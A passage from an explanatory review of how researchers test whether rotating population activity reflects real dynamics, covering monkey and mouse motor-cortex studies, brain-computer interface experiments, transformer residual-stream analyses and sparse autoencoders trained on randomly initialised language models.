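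One commenter on the post also cautioned against dismissing every such curve. In some systems that develop in stages, the commenter had seen the turning point of the second component line up with the middle of the development, but had not finished a proof.

### Activations from layer to layer

In a transformer, the architecture of most language models, each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. Some researchers treat the layers as moments in time and the vector as a moving state. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, took this approach from neuroscience, including work on motor cortex. They recorded the vector in Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of 1,000 text samples. The model has 32 layers that each update the vector twice, so each sample gave 64 successive states of 4,096 numbers.

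They plotted each of the 4,096 units separately, with its value against its rate of change across layers. The resulting paths made 10.74 turns on average. When they shuffled the layer order 1,000 times for each unit as a control, the average fell to about zero. They described the units as tracing unstable periodic orbits.

The shuffle removes the continuity between layers along with any rotation, and they reported no control that preserves the continuity. Such a control matters because a signal that rises and falls always turns clockwise when its value is plotted horizontally and its rate of change vertically. It moves right while its rate of change is positive and left while it is negative. A random walk also turns, by an amount we can calculate.

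Let the value change by independent normal steps $\xi_1, \xi_2, \ldots$, and estimate the rate of change in the usual way, as half the difference between the two neighbouring values. The movement from one point in the plot to the next is then

$$\big(\xi_{l+1},\ \tfrac12(\xi_{l+2}-\xi_l)\big)$$

Stretching the vertical axis by $\sqrt2$ gives both coordinates the same variance and leaves the total number of turns practically unchanged. Each movement then has a correlation of $1/\sqrt2$ with the previous one turned clockwise by 90 degrees. For normally distributed movements like these, the average turn is that correlation times a quarter-turn. The 64 points give 62 changes of direction, and so

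$$62 \times \frac{1}{\sqrt2} \times \frac14 \approx 11.0\ \text{turns}$$

A random walk would therefore turn about as often as Llama's units did. The units are not necessarily random walks, since their steps grow with depth and may depend on each other, but 10.74 turns are not evidence of periodic orbits.

Fernando and Guitchounts also used PCA to plot the whole vector's path, which curved and was similar for all samples. They did not compare it with a random walk. The similarity could come from a path common to all inputs, the counterpart of the cross-condition mean, which they did not subtract. *The purposeful drunkard* describes layer-by-layer plots in which others read one component as a process that grows with depth and another as one that peaks and then fades, which is the impression a parabola gives.

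Their strongest evidence comes from an intervention in which they moved the vector to chosen points in the plane of the first two components and let the model continue. The path stayed closer to its normal course after moves at layers 7, 15 and 23 than after moves at layer 0 or 31. Each move also erased the vector's components outside the plane, and they acknowledge that the model might respond differently to subtler changes.

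The 2025 measures describe how far and how fast the vector moves but not in which directions, so *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) fits a separate linear operator to the layer-to-layer changes for each topic. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) reports that the vector's motion does not by itself determine the computation.

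Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, added a better control. In three language models, they calculated each layer's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a small change in the vector before the layer alters the vector after it. They repeated this on a copy of one of the models, OLMo 3 7B, with its initial random weights. This control keeps the architecture, including the way each layer adds to the previous state, so comparing it with the trained model can separate the effects of training from what was already there.

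About 98% of the eigenvalues came in complex pairs, which were interpreted as rotations. A similar percentage would be expected by chance, since a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of independent normal numbers has only about $\sqrt{2\times4096/\pi} \approx 51$ real eigenvalues, and the other 98.8% come in complex pairs.

The comparison with the untrained copy is more informative. It uses a score that measures how closely the input directions a layer amplifies most match the output directions it maps them to. The score is 1 for a layer that only stretches or shrinks and about 0.016 for a pure rotation. Training lowered it from 0.64 to 0.43 in the early layers of OLMo, from 0.95 to 0.65 in the middle layers and from 0.98 to 0.86 in the late ones. The drop is learned, but it need not mean that the layers rotate anything, because unrelated input and output directions also score about 0.016.

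## Whether the rotations come from motor cortex, sensory feedback or other input

A rotation can pass every test in the earlier sections and still begin outside the recorded area, for example in the moving arm, in other parts of the cortex or in the thalamus, a structure beneath the cortex that relays signals to it. To find out where rotations begin, researchers have simulated arms, pushed monkeys' arms and used neural activity to control cursors directly.

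### What a partial recording leaves undetermined

In the dynamical view's equation, $\dot{\mathbf{r}} = f(\mathbf{r}) + \mathbf{u}$, the function $f$ describes the circuit and $\mathbf{u}$ the input. An experimenter who records $\mathbf{r}$ can work out its rate of change, but not how much of that change belongs to each term. Whatever $f$ we choose, the input

$$\mathbf{u}(t) = \dot{\mathbf{r}}(t) - f(\mathbf{r}(t))$$

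makes the equation fit perfectly. Churchland and colleagues left out the input when they fitted their matrix, so the matrix also absorbs any input that the recorded state happens to predict.

The extreme case is a population that only relays. Suppose that activity rotates in an unrecorded area and that two recorded neurons copy it, so that their rates, apart from a constant, are $r_1 = \cos\omega t$ and $r_2 = \sin\omega t$. Then

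$$\dot r_1 = -\omega r_2, \qquad \dot r_2 = \omega r_1$$

which is exactly the equation of a skew-symmetric matrix. jPCA would fit these data almost perfectly, although neither neuron has any effect on the other. If the unrecorded area also sets the starting phase, the neurons' state during preparation would predict the rest of the movement, as it did in 2012.

Single trials can help with part of this problem. *Residual dynamics resolves recurrent contributions to neural computation* (Galgali, Sahani and Mante, 2023) analysed residuals, the deviations of each trial from the average path for its condition. If the input is the same on every trial, subtracting the average removes it, and the residuals show how the circuit responds to small disturbances. In the relay example, a chance burst in one recorded neuron would die out without affecting the other, whereas in a real oscillator the disturbance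 would rotate. But unrecorded areas also vary from trial to trial, and a relay would pass on their deviations, including any rotation.

### A simulated arm with and without recurrent connections

In a simulation, the researcher knows every connection and every input. In *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues trained networks to control a simulated arm with a shoulder, an elbow and six muscles. Each network had two layers of 500 units, and the second layer drove the muscles. The network received the joint angles, joint velocities and muscle activity after 50 milliseconds, a delay like that in a real body. In one task, loads pushed the arm about 3 centimetres away, and the network had to bring it back with no information about the load except this feedback. In another, the arm reached for one of 32 targets after a go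 signal.

The researchers then trained networks without recurrent connections (those between units in the same layer) and without each unit's memory of its own previous activity. Activity in such a network can change only when its input changes, yet the activity still rotated. The table gives the fits over six principal components, along with those for monkeys that performed the pushing task.

| Population | Task | $R^2$, skew-symmetric | $R^2$, any matrix | Fastest rotation (cycles per second) |
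|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with recurrent connections | Pushes | 0.55 | 0.83 | 2.0 |
| Network without them | Pushes | 0.43 | 0.54 | 1.0 |
| Network with recurrent connections | Reaches | 0.70 | 0.83 | 2.1 |
| Network without them | Reaches | 0.46 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Monkeys, motor cortex | Pushes | 0.41 | 0.50 | 1.3 |
| Monkeys, somatosensory and parietal cortex | Pushes | 0.49 | 0.56 | 1.7 |

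Without recurrent connections, the rotation was slower and fitted less well. It was still stronger than in maximum entropy surrogates, which keep the correlations across neurons, times and conditions (p = 0.02 for pushes and 0.01 for reaches). Fits with an unrestricted matrix were not significantly better than in the surrogates (p = 0.3 for pushes and 0.15 for reaches).

The rotation comes from the mechanics of the arm. A joint's angle lags its velocity. If a push makes the angle follow $A\sin\omega t$, the velocity follows $A\omega\cos\omega t$, and a plot of velocity against angle runs clockwise. A push in the opposite direction makes $A$ negative, so the path starts on the opposite side of the plot but still runs clockwise. Feedback about joint angle and velocity can therefore satisfy the main criterion from 2012, that the state rotates in the same direction in every condition. The velocity-tuned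 neurons that Churchland and colleagues simulated could not satisfy it because they carried only one of the two signals during the movement.

A third task tested this explanation. The arm had to follow a target moving at constant velocity, so the arm's angle kept changing while its velocity barely did. The skew-symmetric fit fell to 0.04 for the joint signals and to 0.13 for the networks both with and without recurrent connections. In the recurrent network, this fit was still significantly better than the surrogates'. So a population can pass the surrogate test even when rotation explains very little of its activity.

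In the networks without recurrent connections, the rotation comes from a loop between the network and the arm. The network's commands move the arm, the arm's movement changes the feedback, and the feedback changes the next command. This loop is a dynamical system, and the fitted matrix describes it even though no part of the network could sustain the rotation by itself. We can call the dynamics autonomous only if we count the arm as part of the system.

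These models show that feedback alone can produce rotation, but not how much of the rotation in a real cortex comes from feedback. In the recurrent network, feedback contributed about twice as much as the recurrent connections to the total signal arriving at a typical first-layer unit. Kalidindi and colleagues warn against applying this ratio to a brain, and their other simulation results support the warning. When they replaced the joint angles with the position and velocity of the hand in ordinary spatial coordinates, the fit for the pushing task fell from 0.55 to 0.20. It rose again to 0.50 when they began training with stronger random connections. A modeller's choices can therefore considerably change the strength of the rotation in networks that solve the same task.

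The researchers also predicted the second layer's activity almost perfectly from the feedback and task signals ($R^2 = 0.99$). This is weak evidence about what causes the activity, because the network and its feedback form a loop in which the feedback is itself a delayed result of that activity.

### Rotations in monkeys whose arms were pushed

Kalidindi and colleagues next looked for the same rotations in recordings from seven monkeys. Five wore a robotic exoskeleton that pushed the arm at the shoulder and elbow, and the other two held a robotic handle. The activity rotated about as strongly in somatosensory and parietal areas, which process touch and body position, as it did in motor cortex. During ordinary reaches by two of the monkeys, the skew-symmetric fit in one somatosensory area averaged 0.51.

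Rotation is therefore not unique to motor cortex, but the recordings do not show which area leads. Somatosensory cortex could receive the rotation from the arm and pass it on to motor cortex. The signal could also travel the other way, because the brain sends copies of motor commands to areas that estimate the body's position.

Muscle activity again did not rotate. Its skew-symmetric fits were between 0.02 and 0.09 in the four monkeys with muscle recordings. The significance of these low values was hard to test because the maximum entropy test became unreliable with fewer than about 30 signals. Even the neurons' rotations lost significance in samples as small as the set of muscles, so a non-significant result for the muscles would have been uninformative. The researchers instead compared the muscles with 1,000 equally small random samples of neurons, and the muscles fitted significantly worse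 in three of the four monkeys. The joint angles and velocities fitted better than the samples of neurons.

Feedback can't explain activity that comes before the movement. Kalidindi and colleagues acknowledge that complex activity begins 100 to 150 milliseconds before the hand moves, that their model does not reproduce it, and that it must come from processing within the brain. In the 2012 study, the hand was still for roughly the first 150 of the 200 milliseconds analysed. Sensory signals from the limb take about 20 milliseconds to reach the cortex, so feedback about the hand's movement could have influenced only about the last 30. For reaches, Kalidindi and colleagues analysed the 300 milliseconds after the movement began, when feedback is plentiful.

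The two results are compatible. Processing in the brain could start the rotation, and feedback could partly drive it once the arm is moving. But even if the rotation starts in the brain, it may not start in motor cortex, because the thalamus and other cortical areas are also active before a movement.

### Grasping and continuous input

If motor cortex generated movements in general through rotating activity, we would expect to find rotations when a monkey grasps an object. *Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp* (Suresh, Goodman et al., 2020) tested this with monkeys trained to keep the shoulder and elbow still while a robotic arm brought objects to the hand. The analysis used only the activity before the hand touched the object. jPCA found the usual rotation in motor cortex during reaching, but only a weak one or none during grasping.

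The activity could still have followed dynamics too complex for jPCA. To check this, the researchers used LFADS, which trains an artificial network to model each trial as the output of a dynamical system that can be nonlinear and have many dimensions. If the activity does come from such a system, LFADS should remove noise and make the movement easier to decode from the neurons. For reaching, the share of variance in the joint angles that a decoder could predict rose from 0.57 to 0.93. For grasping, LFADS helped very little, and the share stayed below 0.5.

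They also measured tangling, which is high when nearly identical states lead to very different changes. The usual definition, for a small constant $\varepsilon$, is

$$Q(t) = \max_{t'} \frac{\lVert \dot{\mathbf{x}}_t - \dot{\mathbf{x}}_{t'}\rVert^2}{\lVert \mathbf{x}_t - \mathbf{x}_{t'}\rVert^2 + \varepsilon}$$

When the state follows a circle at speed $\omega$, nearby points have similar rates of change, and $Q$ never exceeds $\omega^2$. On a figure of eight, $Q$ becomes very large at the crossing point because the state passes through it in two directions and the denominator there is only $\varepsilon$. An autonomous system cannot cross its own path like this, since the same state must always lead to the same change. Motor cortex was much less tangled than the movement of the arm during reaching, but during grasping it was at least as tangled as the movement of the hand and about as tangled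 as somatosensory cortex.

Suresh and colleagues suggest that motor cortex receives more input during grasping than during reaching, or input that disturbs the cortex's own dynamics more. They also acknowledge that grasping could involve dynamics in many more dimensions than their recordings could resolve. Anatomy alone does not explain the difference well, because activity in the hand area rotated when people with ALS moved a finger to steer a cursor.

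The results for grasping make it harder to dismiss the rotation during reaching as something jPCA finds in any motor cortex data. But they can't show that motor cortex generates the rotation, because activity in an area driven by input can rotate if the input does. Suresh and colleagues chose somatosensory cortex as an example of an area driven mainly by input, and Kalidindi and colleagues later found rotations in somatosensory areas too.

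Schwartz, Mao and Hasse (2026) take the case for input further in a preprint, *Continuous input drives motor cortical dynamics during reaching*. They recorded from monkeys' motor cortex and found a series of distinct changes in the population's state during a reach. They then built hybrid networks, which combine artificial connections with recorded firing rates, and fed them input from simulated outside neurons that were active in episodes. This input caused the networks to reproduce both the firing rates of single neurons and the changes of state.

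This shows that input can produce the rotations, and Schwartz and colleagues themselves call it a "plausible agent". But the network that Michaels and colleagues trained to produce reaches also generated realistic activity, mostly through its own connections. Almost any circuit can fit a recording if it is given the right input, so a good fit by either kind of model does not rule out the other.

### Asking monkeys to run their activity backwards

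Reanalyses and simulations cannot show whether neural activity in the cortex could have taken a different path, because they only compare the paths it took with paths that a computer produced. The activity may always follow the same path because the animal's circuits allow no other, or because the animal has never had a reason to produce a different one.

In *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity*, Oby, Degenhart and colleagues (2025) gave monkeys a brain-computer interface, which reads the firing rates of neurons in motor cortex and turns them into the movement of a cursor on a screen. The experimenter decides how firing rates translate into movement, and so can choose which pattern of activity the animal must produce to succeed. The researchers observed the paths that the population state took naturally, then set tasks that the monkeys could solve only by departing from them.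 In one task, the activity had to pass through its natural sequence in reverse.

The cursor gave the monkeys real-time feedback about their own neural activity, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *neural population activity is a one way highway*. Carnegie Mellon University says this feedback showed them how to break the natural sequence, and that doing so would earn them a reward. fmread's summary of the experiment, *Dynamical Constraints on Neural Population Activity*, describes one task with an intermediate target and another in which the cursor had to stay on a path that became narrower. Even so, the monkeys failed to change the order of their activity in any useful way. Aaron Batista, whose team at Pittsburgh worked on the experiment, called it "nearly impossible" for them.

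A short calculation shows why reversal is such a demanding test. Suppose that the natural path follows $\dot{\mathbf{x}} = M\mathbf{x}$ and takes time $T$. The reversed path $\mathbf{y}(t) = \mathbf{x}(T-t)$ passes through the same states, but its rate of change has the opposite sign:

$$\dot{\mathbf{y}} = -M\mathbf{y}$$

If the circuit keeps following $M$, an input has to supply the difference:

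$$\mathbf{u} = \dot{\mathbf{y}} - M\mathbf{y} = -2M\mathbf{y}$$

The input must cancel the natural motion and produce an equal motion in the other direction. For a rotation at speed $\omega$, the input's strength is $2\omega$ times the distance from the origin.

The reversed path is also an unusually well-matched null. Only the direction of time has changed, so it has the same firing rates, smoothness, and correlations between neurons and between conditions as the natural path. If smoothness, tuning and correlations between neurons were the only limits on the activity, the monkeys should have been able to produce the reversed path as easily as the natural one.

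This makes the failure stronger evidence of a constraint than any reanalysis. An artifact of PCA could explain a curve in a plot, but not why a monkey failed to move a cursor for a reward. The mechanics of the arm did not dictate the path either, because the monkey's neural activity, not its hand, controlled the cursor. The result is therefore also evidence against the idea that neurons fire in a regular order only because ordinary movements require it.

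The experiment doesn't show where the constraint comes from. Oby and colleagues think their result supports network models in which the connections between neurons shape how activity changes over time. But the relevant network could include much more than motor cortex. If the recorded neurons only relayed a pattern from the thalamus or another cortical area, the monkey would have to reverse the activity there, and it might fail for the same reason. A loop between motor cortex and other areas would also give the same result.

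The monkeys' failure also depends on how long they had to learn. *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained* (Orsborn, 2025), a commentary on the study, describes the finding as evidence that the dynamics cannot change rapidly. Months of practice might alter connections that a monkey can't override within an experiment. The experiment also didn't test jPCA. It required the monkeys to violate the natural time course of their activity, whatever its shape, so the result supports lawful dynamics in general more than rotation in particular.

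### Activity that people could hold still

A different brain-computer interface experiment seems at first to contradict this result. In *Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied two men, JJ and RD, who had lost the use of their hands after spinal cord injuries. Both had electrodes in the hand area of motor cortex and moved a cursor by imagining hand movements. The researchers made the cursor either fast or slow, so that the men needed an average of 0.43 and 0.79 seconds for a fast movement and 1.91 and 2.07 seconds for a slow one. The computer assisted slightly with the fast movements, which are hard to control precisely.

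At the start of every movement, the population state changed quickly. The speed of change then dropped by about 92%, almost to its resting value, while the cursor was still moving. A decoder could still identify the intended target during this steady phase, so the neurons were not idle. The men had apparently brought their neural activity to a particular state and kept it there until the cursor arrived.

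Fast and slow movements towards the same target began in similar neural states and only later diverged. Yin and colleagues take this as evidence of input from outside the local circuit, because in an autonomous system the same state always leads to the same future. The pattern also appeared in RD when fast and slow trials alternated unpredictably, so he could not have prepared differently for them. It appeared again when the cursor's speed setting stayed the same and the targets lay at different distances.

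The argument is good but not conclusive, because "the same state" refers only to the recorded neurons. Two trials with identical activity in a few hundred recorded neurons can still differ in the millions of unrecorded ones, some of them in motor cortex. A nonlinear autonomous system could also produce some of the differences. The researchers tested this with a model that switches between several sets of linear dynamics. Two sets were enough, and adding more did not produce separate steady states for fast and slow movements. They accept that this does not exclude every nonlinear system.

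The rotational (skew-symmetric) share of the linear dynamics fitted to the activity varied between sessions, participants, tasks and parts of motor cortex. It was not reliably higher during the fast opening phase than during the steady one. On this evidence, the dynamics slow down at the transition between the phases, but rotation does not stop.

Neither man received normal sensation from a moving hand, yet both produced the rapid change at the start of a movement. That change therefore does not require signals from a moving limb, although the sight of the cursor may have contributed to what came later.

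Yin and colleagues also suggest that there are no constraints on the paths by which activity reaches different states. Their experiment can't support this, since nobody asked the men to make their activity follow an unnatural path. Holding activity still is also easier than reversing it. In the linear example, keeping the state at a point $\mathbf{x}$ requires the input $-M\mathbf{x}$, half the input needed to move it backwards through that point. Holding still may not even require an input that opposes the circuit, because the dynamics could contain a resting point for each target, where activity settles naturally. Consistent with this, the flow in the switching model slowed in the steady phase. The monkeys' failure to reverse their activity is therefore compatible with the men's success in holding it still. Together, these results are evidence against the view that motor cortex activity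 must keep rotating once a movement has begun, and also against the view that it can follow any path.

### A resting rotation that predicts behaviour

Chen and colleagues started instead with activity that no task had evoked. As described above, they found that the phase of a resting rotation predicts whether a mouse will pull a lever. How they found the rotation affects what we can infer about its origin.

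They analysed published recordings from 25 mice, which cover 44 regions across the surface of the cortex and rely on a protein that glows when neurons are active. For any plane with coordinates $x_1$ and $x_2$, measured from the centre of the data, they calculated

$$j = x_1\dot x_2 - x_2\dot x_1$$

For a state that circles at angular speed $\omega$ and radius $R$, $j$ equals $\omega R^2$, with a sign that depends on the direction of rotation. Rotational component analysis (RCA) searches for the plane in which the average of $j$ is largest compared with its fluctuations. It omits jPCA's first step of discarding directions with little variance.

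The plane that RCA found held only 0.6% of the variance, while the first two principal components held 87% and rotated weakly. Chen and colleagues also fitted both methods to single trials from a set of monkey reaches. For one condition, they divided the average amount of rotation by its variation between trials, which gave 0.89 in the RCA plane and 0.05 in the jPCA plane. This comparison favors RCA because RCA looks for something very similar to what the ratio measures. Even so, the low figure for jPCA shows that it can miss a rotation when other activity is stronger.

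A search through 44 dimensions for the most consistent rotation will always find one, so the result needs to be compared with a control. The researchers shuffled the time points of each recording, repeated the search and found only weak, disorganised circulation. Surrogate data that kept the smoothness of the recordings and the correlations between regions would have been a more demanding test.

The link with behaviour does not depend on that control. Chen and colleagues chose the plane using only resting activity and no task information. They then measured how steeply the probability of a lever pull changed with the neural state's position in the plane when a randomly timed cue sounded. The slope was 0.151, compared with 0.078 for the jPCA plane and 0.050 for the principal components. The slope of 0.151 was also near the top of the range for 2,000 random planes. Random planes are a fair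 comparison here because they test whether any plane would have predicted behaviour equally well.

The predictions were only modestly accurate for individual trials. In held-out sessions, a randomly chosen trial with a response got a higher score than a randomly chosen trial without one 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers also used pupil width as a measure of alertness to check whether alertness could explain the link. In the trials with pupil data, the neural state scored 61% and pupil width scored 54%, and combining them brought no improvement. Pupil width is an imperfect measure of alertness, so this result makes alertness a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

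Over the mice's 15 days of training, the natural rotational flow of activity before the cue also stayed largely the same, while the response to the cue grew stronger. This fits well with the monkeys' inability to change their natural sequences, and suggests that animals can learn by changing how an input acts on existing dynamics. But the mice had no need to change the flow, so its stability does not show that they couldn't.

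The rotation involved regions in both hemispheres, with large contributions from motor and somatosensory areas. The strongest link in the fitted pattern ran from the right primary motor cortex to a region near the back of the left hemisphere. Chen and colleagues warn that such links follow from the mathematics of the plane and do not measure connections or causal influence. To locate the source, researchers would have to disturb one region during the rotation and check whether activity in the others keeps its usual timing.

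## Sparse autoencoders trained on random transformers

A researcher studying an artificial network can easily repeat the whole analysis on a copy with random weights, like the copies of BERT and OLMo described above. Neuroscientists cannot run the equivalent experiment on a monkey, which would require replacing its motor cortex with randomly connected neurons, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the activity still rotates.

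### Saliency maps and edge detectors

Researchers used an earlier version of this control on image classifiers. A saliency map marks the pixels that matter most to a classifier's decision, and researchers often judged such maps by how sensible they looked. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomised the weights of Inception v3, a photograph classifier, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the resulting maps with those from the trained network.

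The plain gradient, which measures how much a small change to each pixel would change the classifier's score, gave a very different map once the weights were random. Guided backpropagation, which also sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU, gave almost the same map even when every layer was random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no classifier. They were convincing because a classifier could plausibly depend on an object's edges.

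A very small network shows where the edges come from. Suppose it slides a 3 × 3 filter $w$ over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results to get one output $l$. The gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is then

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the ReLU is on and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform part of the image, neighbouring positions are all on or all off, so the gradient is the same from pixel to pixel. At an edge, some are on and others off, and the gradient changes. This happens with random filters as well as learned ones.

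Whether two other methods, integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input, passed depended on the test statistic. The outline of a bird stayed visible in their maps after Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks of layers, and the maps stayed similar to the originals by a correlation that ignored signs. When the correlation included signs, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

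The researchers also trained networks on images with randomly permuted labels. These networks can memorise their labels but cannot learn any real relation between images and labels. The test with random weights is still used, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier and found that the maps changed considerably.

### A one-layer model with shuffled weights

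*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) used a randomized version of a one-layer transformer to test whether an SAE's latents reflect the language model or only the text. The team shuffled the entries within each weight matrix, which keeps every individual weight but destroys the arrangement, and trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations.

Anthropic's language model Claude wrote an explanation of each latent and used it to predict the latent's activity on new text. The median latent from the shuffled model scored higher on this auto-interpretability test than the median latent from the trained model.

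Many of the shuffled model's latents responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file", which made them easy to explain and predict. The others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of broad contexts such as computer code, and scored about as badly as the trained model's individual neurons. Among latents that responded to more than one token, those from the trained model scored higher.

The trained model's latents also had more understandable effects. Claude used the same explanations to predict which next tokens a latent would make more likely. Its median accuracy was 74% for the trained model's latents, 53% for the trained model's neurons, and 50% (chance) for the shuffled model's latents. SAE training doesn't use these effects, so their agreement with the explanations is independent evidence about the model.

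### Five versions of Pythia

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to deeper models in a paper first called *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The later title, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, attributes the problem to the scores rather than the SAEs.

The experiments used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each model came in five versions that differed in their weights and in their embeddings, the vectors that represent input tokens.

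| Version | Weights of the layers | Embeddings | What the version keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned | Everything |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Learned | Architecture, scale of the weights, learned relations between tokens |
| Re-randomised, embeddings included | Random, as above | Random, but fixed for each token | Architecture, scale of the weights, identity of tokens |
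| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training | Architecture, identity of tokens |
| Noise control | Learned | New random vector each time a token occurs | Architecture and learned weights, but not the identity of tokens |

Heap and colleagues trained each SAE on 100 million tokens of text. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions, with 32 active at a time. They sampled 100 latents per SAE and used Llama 3.1 70B to write an explanation for each one. The model then read passages with certain tokens marked and judged whether the marks fitted the explanation. Guessing gives a score of 0.5, and perfect judgement gives 1.

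### Scores for trained and random models

The trained and random versions had similar auto-interpretability scores at every model size, and the noise control scored much lower. In the three smallest models (70, 160 and 410 million parameters), scores generally fell from the early layers to the late ones, with both learned and random weights. The 1-billion-parameter model showed no such decline. In the largest model, the trained version's scores fell in the later layers, possibly because its latents there are harder to describe in words.

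Measures of reconstruction showed a similar pattern. The random versions' explained variance was broadly closer to that of the trained model than to that of the noise control, which was often far lower. Reconstruction errors tended to fall from layer to layer in the trained and random versions and to rise in the control. Another common measure is how well the model still predicts text when reconstructions replace its activations, but it is useless here because a random model predicts text badly anyway.

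The re-randomised versions resembled the trained model more than the Step 0 version did, especially in the total activity of the latents in larger models. Heap and colleagues suspect this is due to the scale of the weights, which can change a lot during training. Of the two, only the re-randomised versions keep the trained model's scale. A researcher who compares a trained model only with its starting point could therefore mistake an effect of scale for learned structure.

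In these comparisons, "similar" mostly means that the trained and random versions were closer to each other than to the noise control. This is a loose standard, because the control gives a word a new vector every time the word appears and so is easy to beat. The pattern still held when the researchers trained SAEs on ten times as much text for two of the models, and when they varied the SAEs' size and sparsity.

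One of these checks also shows that the auto-interpretability score depends little on the quality of the SAE. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the researchers trained small SAEs with only twice as many latents as dimensions and four latents active at a time. These explained clearly less variance than the standard SAEs but had similar scores.

### How random layers keep the structure of text

Text is already extremely sparse, since each position holds exactly one of roughly 50,000 tokens. The activations of the 410-million-parameter model have 1,024 dimensions, and its SAE has 64 times as many latents (65,536), more than enough for one per token.

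Many latents from the random models do look like this. One from layer 12 of the largest Step 0 model responded to "trainers" in passages about a tennis club, medical simulators and running shoes. Another, from layer 20 of a fully randomised model, responded to "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and the name of a lighting company. These latents respond to a word's spelling rather than its meaning, but a reader finds them meaningful because the words have meanings. The written explanations can also be wrong. The one for "Stark" described nouns for people or entities "possessing or having authority over something".

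The same sparse structure can survive a pass through random weights. Suppose an activation is $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ is a sparse list of features, the columns of $D$ are their directions and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ is a little noise. Multiplying by a weight matrix $W$ gives

$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z} + W\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

The features' directions are now the columns of $WD$, but the list $\mathbf{z}$ is unchanged and therefore still sparse. An SAE trained on the new activations can learn these directions. In a transformer, the token's embedding also remains part of the residual stream in later layers.

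This argument covers only multiplication by a matrix, but real layers also contain nonlinear steps such as ReLU. Heap and colleagues therefore ran a toy experiment. They generated data from 512 known features in 256 dimensions, with an average of five active at a time, and passed it through a random two-layer network with a ReLU. As a control, they used Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation. They then trained SAEs on the inputs and the outputs and measured how sparse the latents could be for a given explained variance.

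Before the inputs passed through the random network, the SAEs needed far less activity to describe the data with real features than to describe the noise. Afterward, the difference was small, because the noise had also become fairly easy to describe sparsely. A random network can therefore produce apparent sparsity from an input that has none. The researchers repeated the test with GloVe, a set of vectors that represent English words, and with Pythia's embeddings. The word vectors were only slightly easier to describe sparsely than matching noise, and a random network again made both sparser.

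The experiments support both explanations, that random layers preserve sparse structure and that they add to it. Heap and colleagues leave open which matters more in a transformer. The noise control runs on trained layers, so it doesn't test random ones directly, but its low auto-interpretability scores suggest that sparsity produced inside a network isn't enough to make latents easy to explain, and that each token also needs a consistent vector.

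### Measuring how abstract a latent is

Heap and colleagues suspected that the random models' latents were simpler, and looked for a number that would show it. For each latent, they took the passages that activated it most and added up its activity on each token. If $p_t$ is the share of the total that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A latent that activates only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one whose activity is split equally among eight tokens has 3 bits.

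In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models, it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way. Despite this difference, the trained and random models had similar auto-interpretability scores.

Entropy is only a rough guide to abstractness. The noise control had high entropy in every layer, although its latents followed no describable pattern. Low entropy can also be misleading. Bricken and colleagues found more than a hundred latents in one SAE that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different context, such as mathematical text. Their entropy would be close to zero, but identifying mathematical text requires the surrounding words.

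The two measures are more informative together. Heap and colleagues plotted entropy against the auto-interpretability score for individual latents from the largest model. In the random versions, latents that responded to more tokens generally had worse scores. The trained version had the same tendency, but some of its latents had both high entropy and a high score, meaning that a single explanation fit each of them even though they responded to many different tokens.

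An average can hide a group like this. Suppose every latent from a random model responds to one token and scores 0.84. In the trained model, suppose that 70% of the latents respond to one token and score 0.9, 20% are abstract and score 0.8, and no explanation works for the remaining 10%, which score 0.5. The trained model's average is

$$0.7\times0.9 + 0.2\times0.8 + 0.1\times0.5 = 0.84$$

so the two averages are identical, even though a fifth of the trained model's latents have no counterpart in the random one. Abstract latents can even lower the average, because they are harder to explain than single words.

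### Other measures that separate trained from random models

Some early criticism concerned the scoring method. A reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* described the results as valid but partly a product of the auto-interpretability pipeline. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, used a different method, in which the judge predicts which passages activate a latent without seeing any marked tokens. In layer 10 of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the trained version scored only slightly higher than the Step 0 version. Heap and colleagues also report similar scores for trained and random versions under this method. The choice of method therefore explains little of the result.

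Tests with labelled text distinguished the trained model from the random one more clearly. In sparse probing, a simple classifier predicts a property, such as a person's profession, from only a few latents. The trained model's SAEs did clearly better at this and at removing an unwanted association from a classifier, such as one between gender and profession. But part of this advantage comes from the activations themselves, since a classifier given the whole activation was right 94% of the time for the trained model and 84% for the random one.

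The random model scored better on one test, which measures whether removing certain latents impairs recognition of one category but not others. *SAEBench* cautions against reading much into this, because classifiers on the random model start from lower accuracy. The random model was also the Step 0 version, so differences in weight scale could have affected all of these comparisons.

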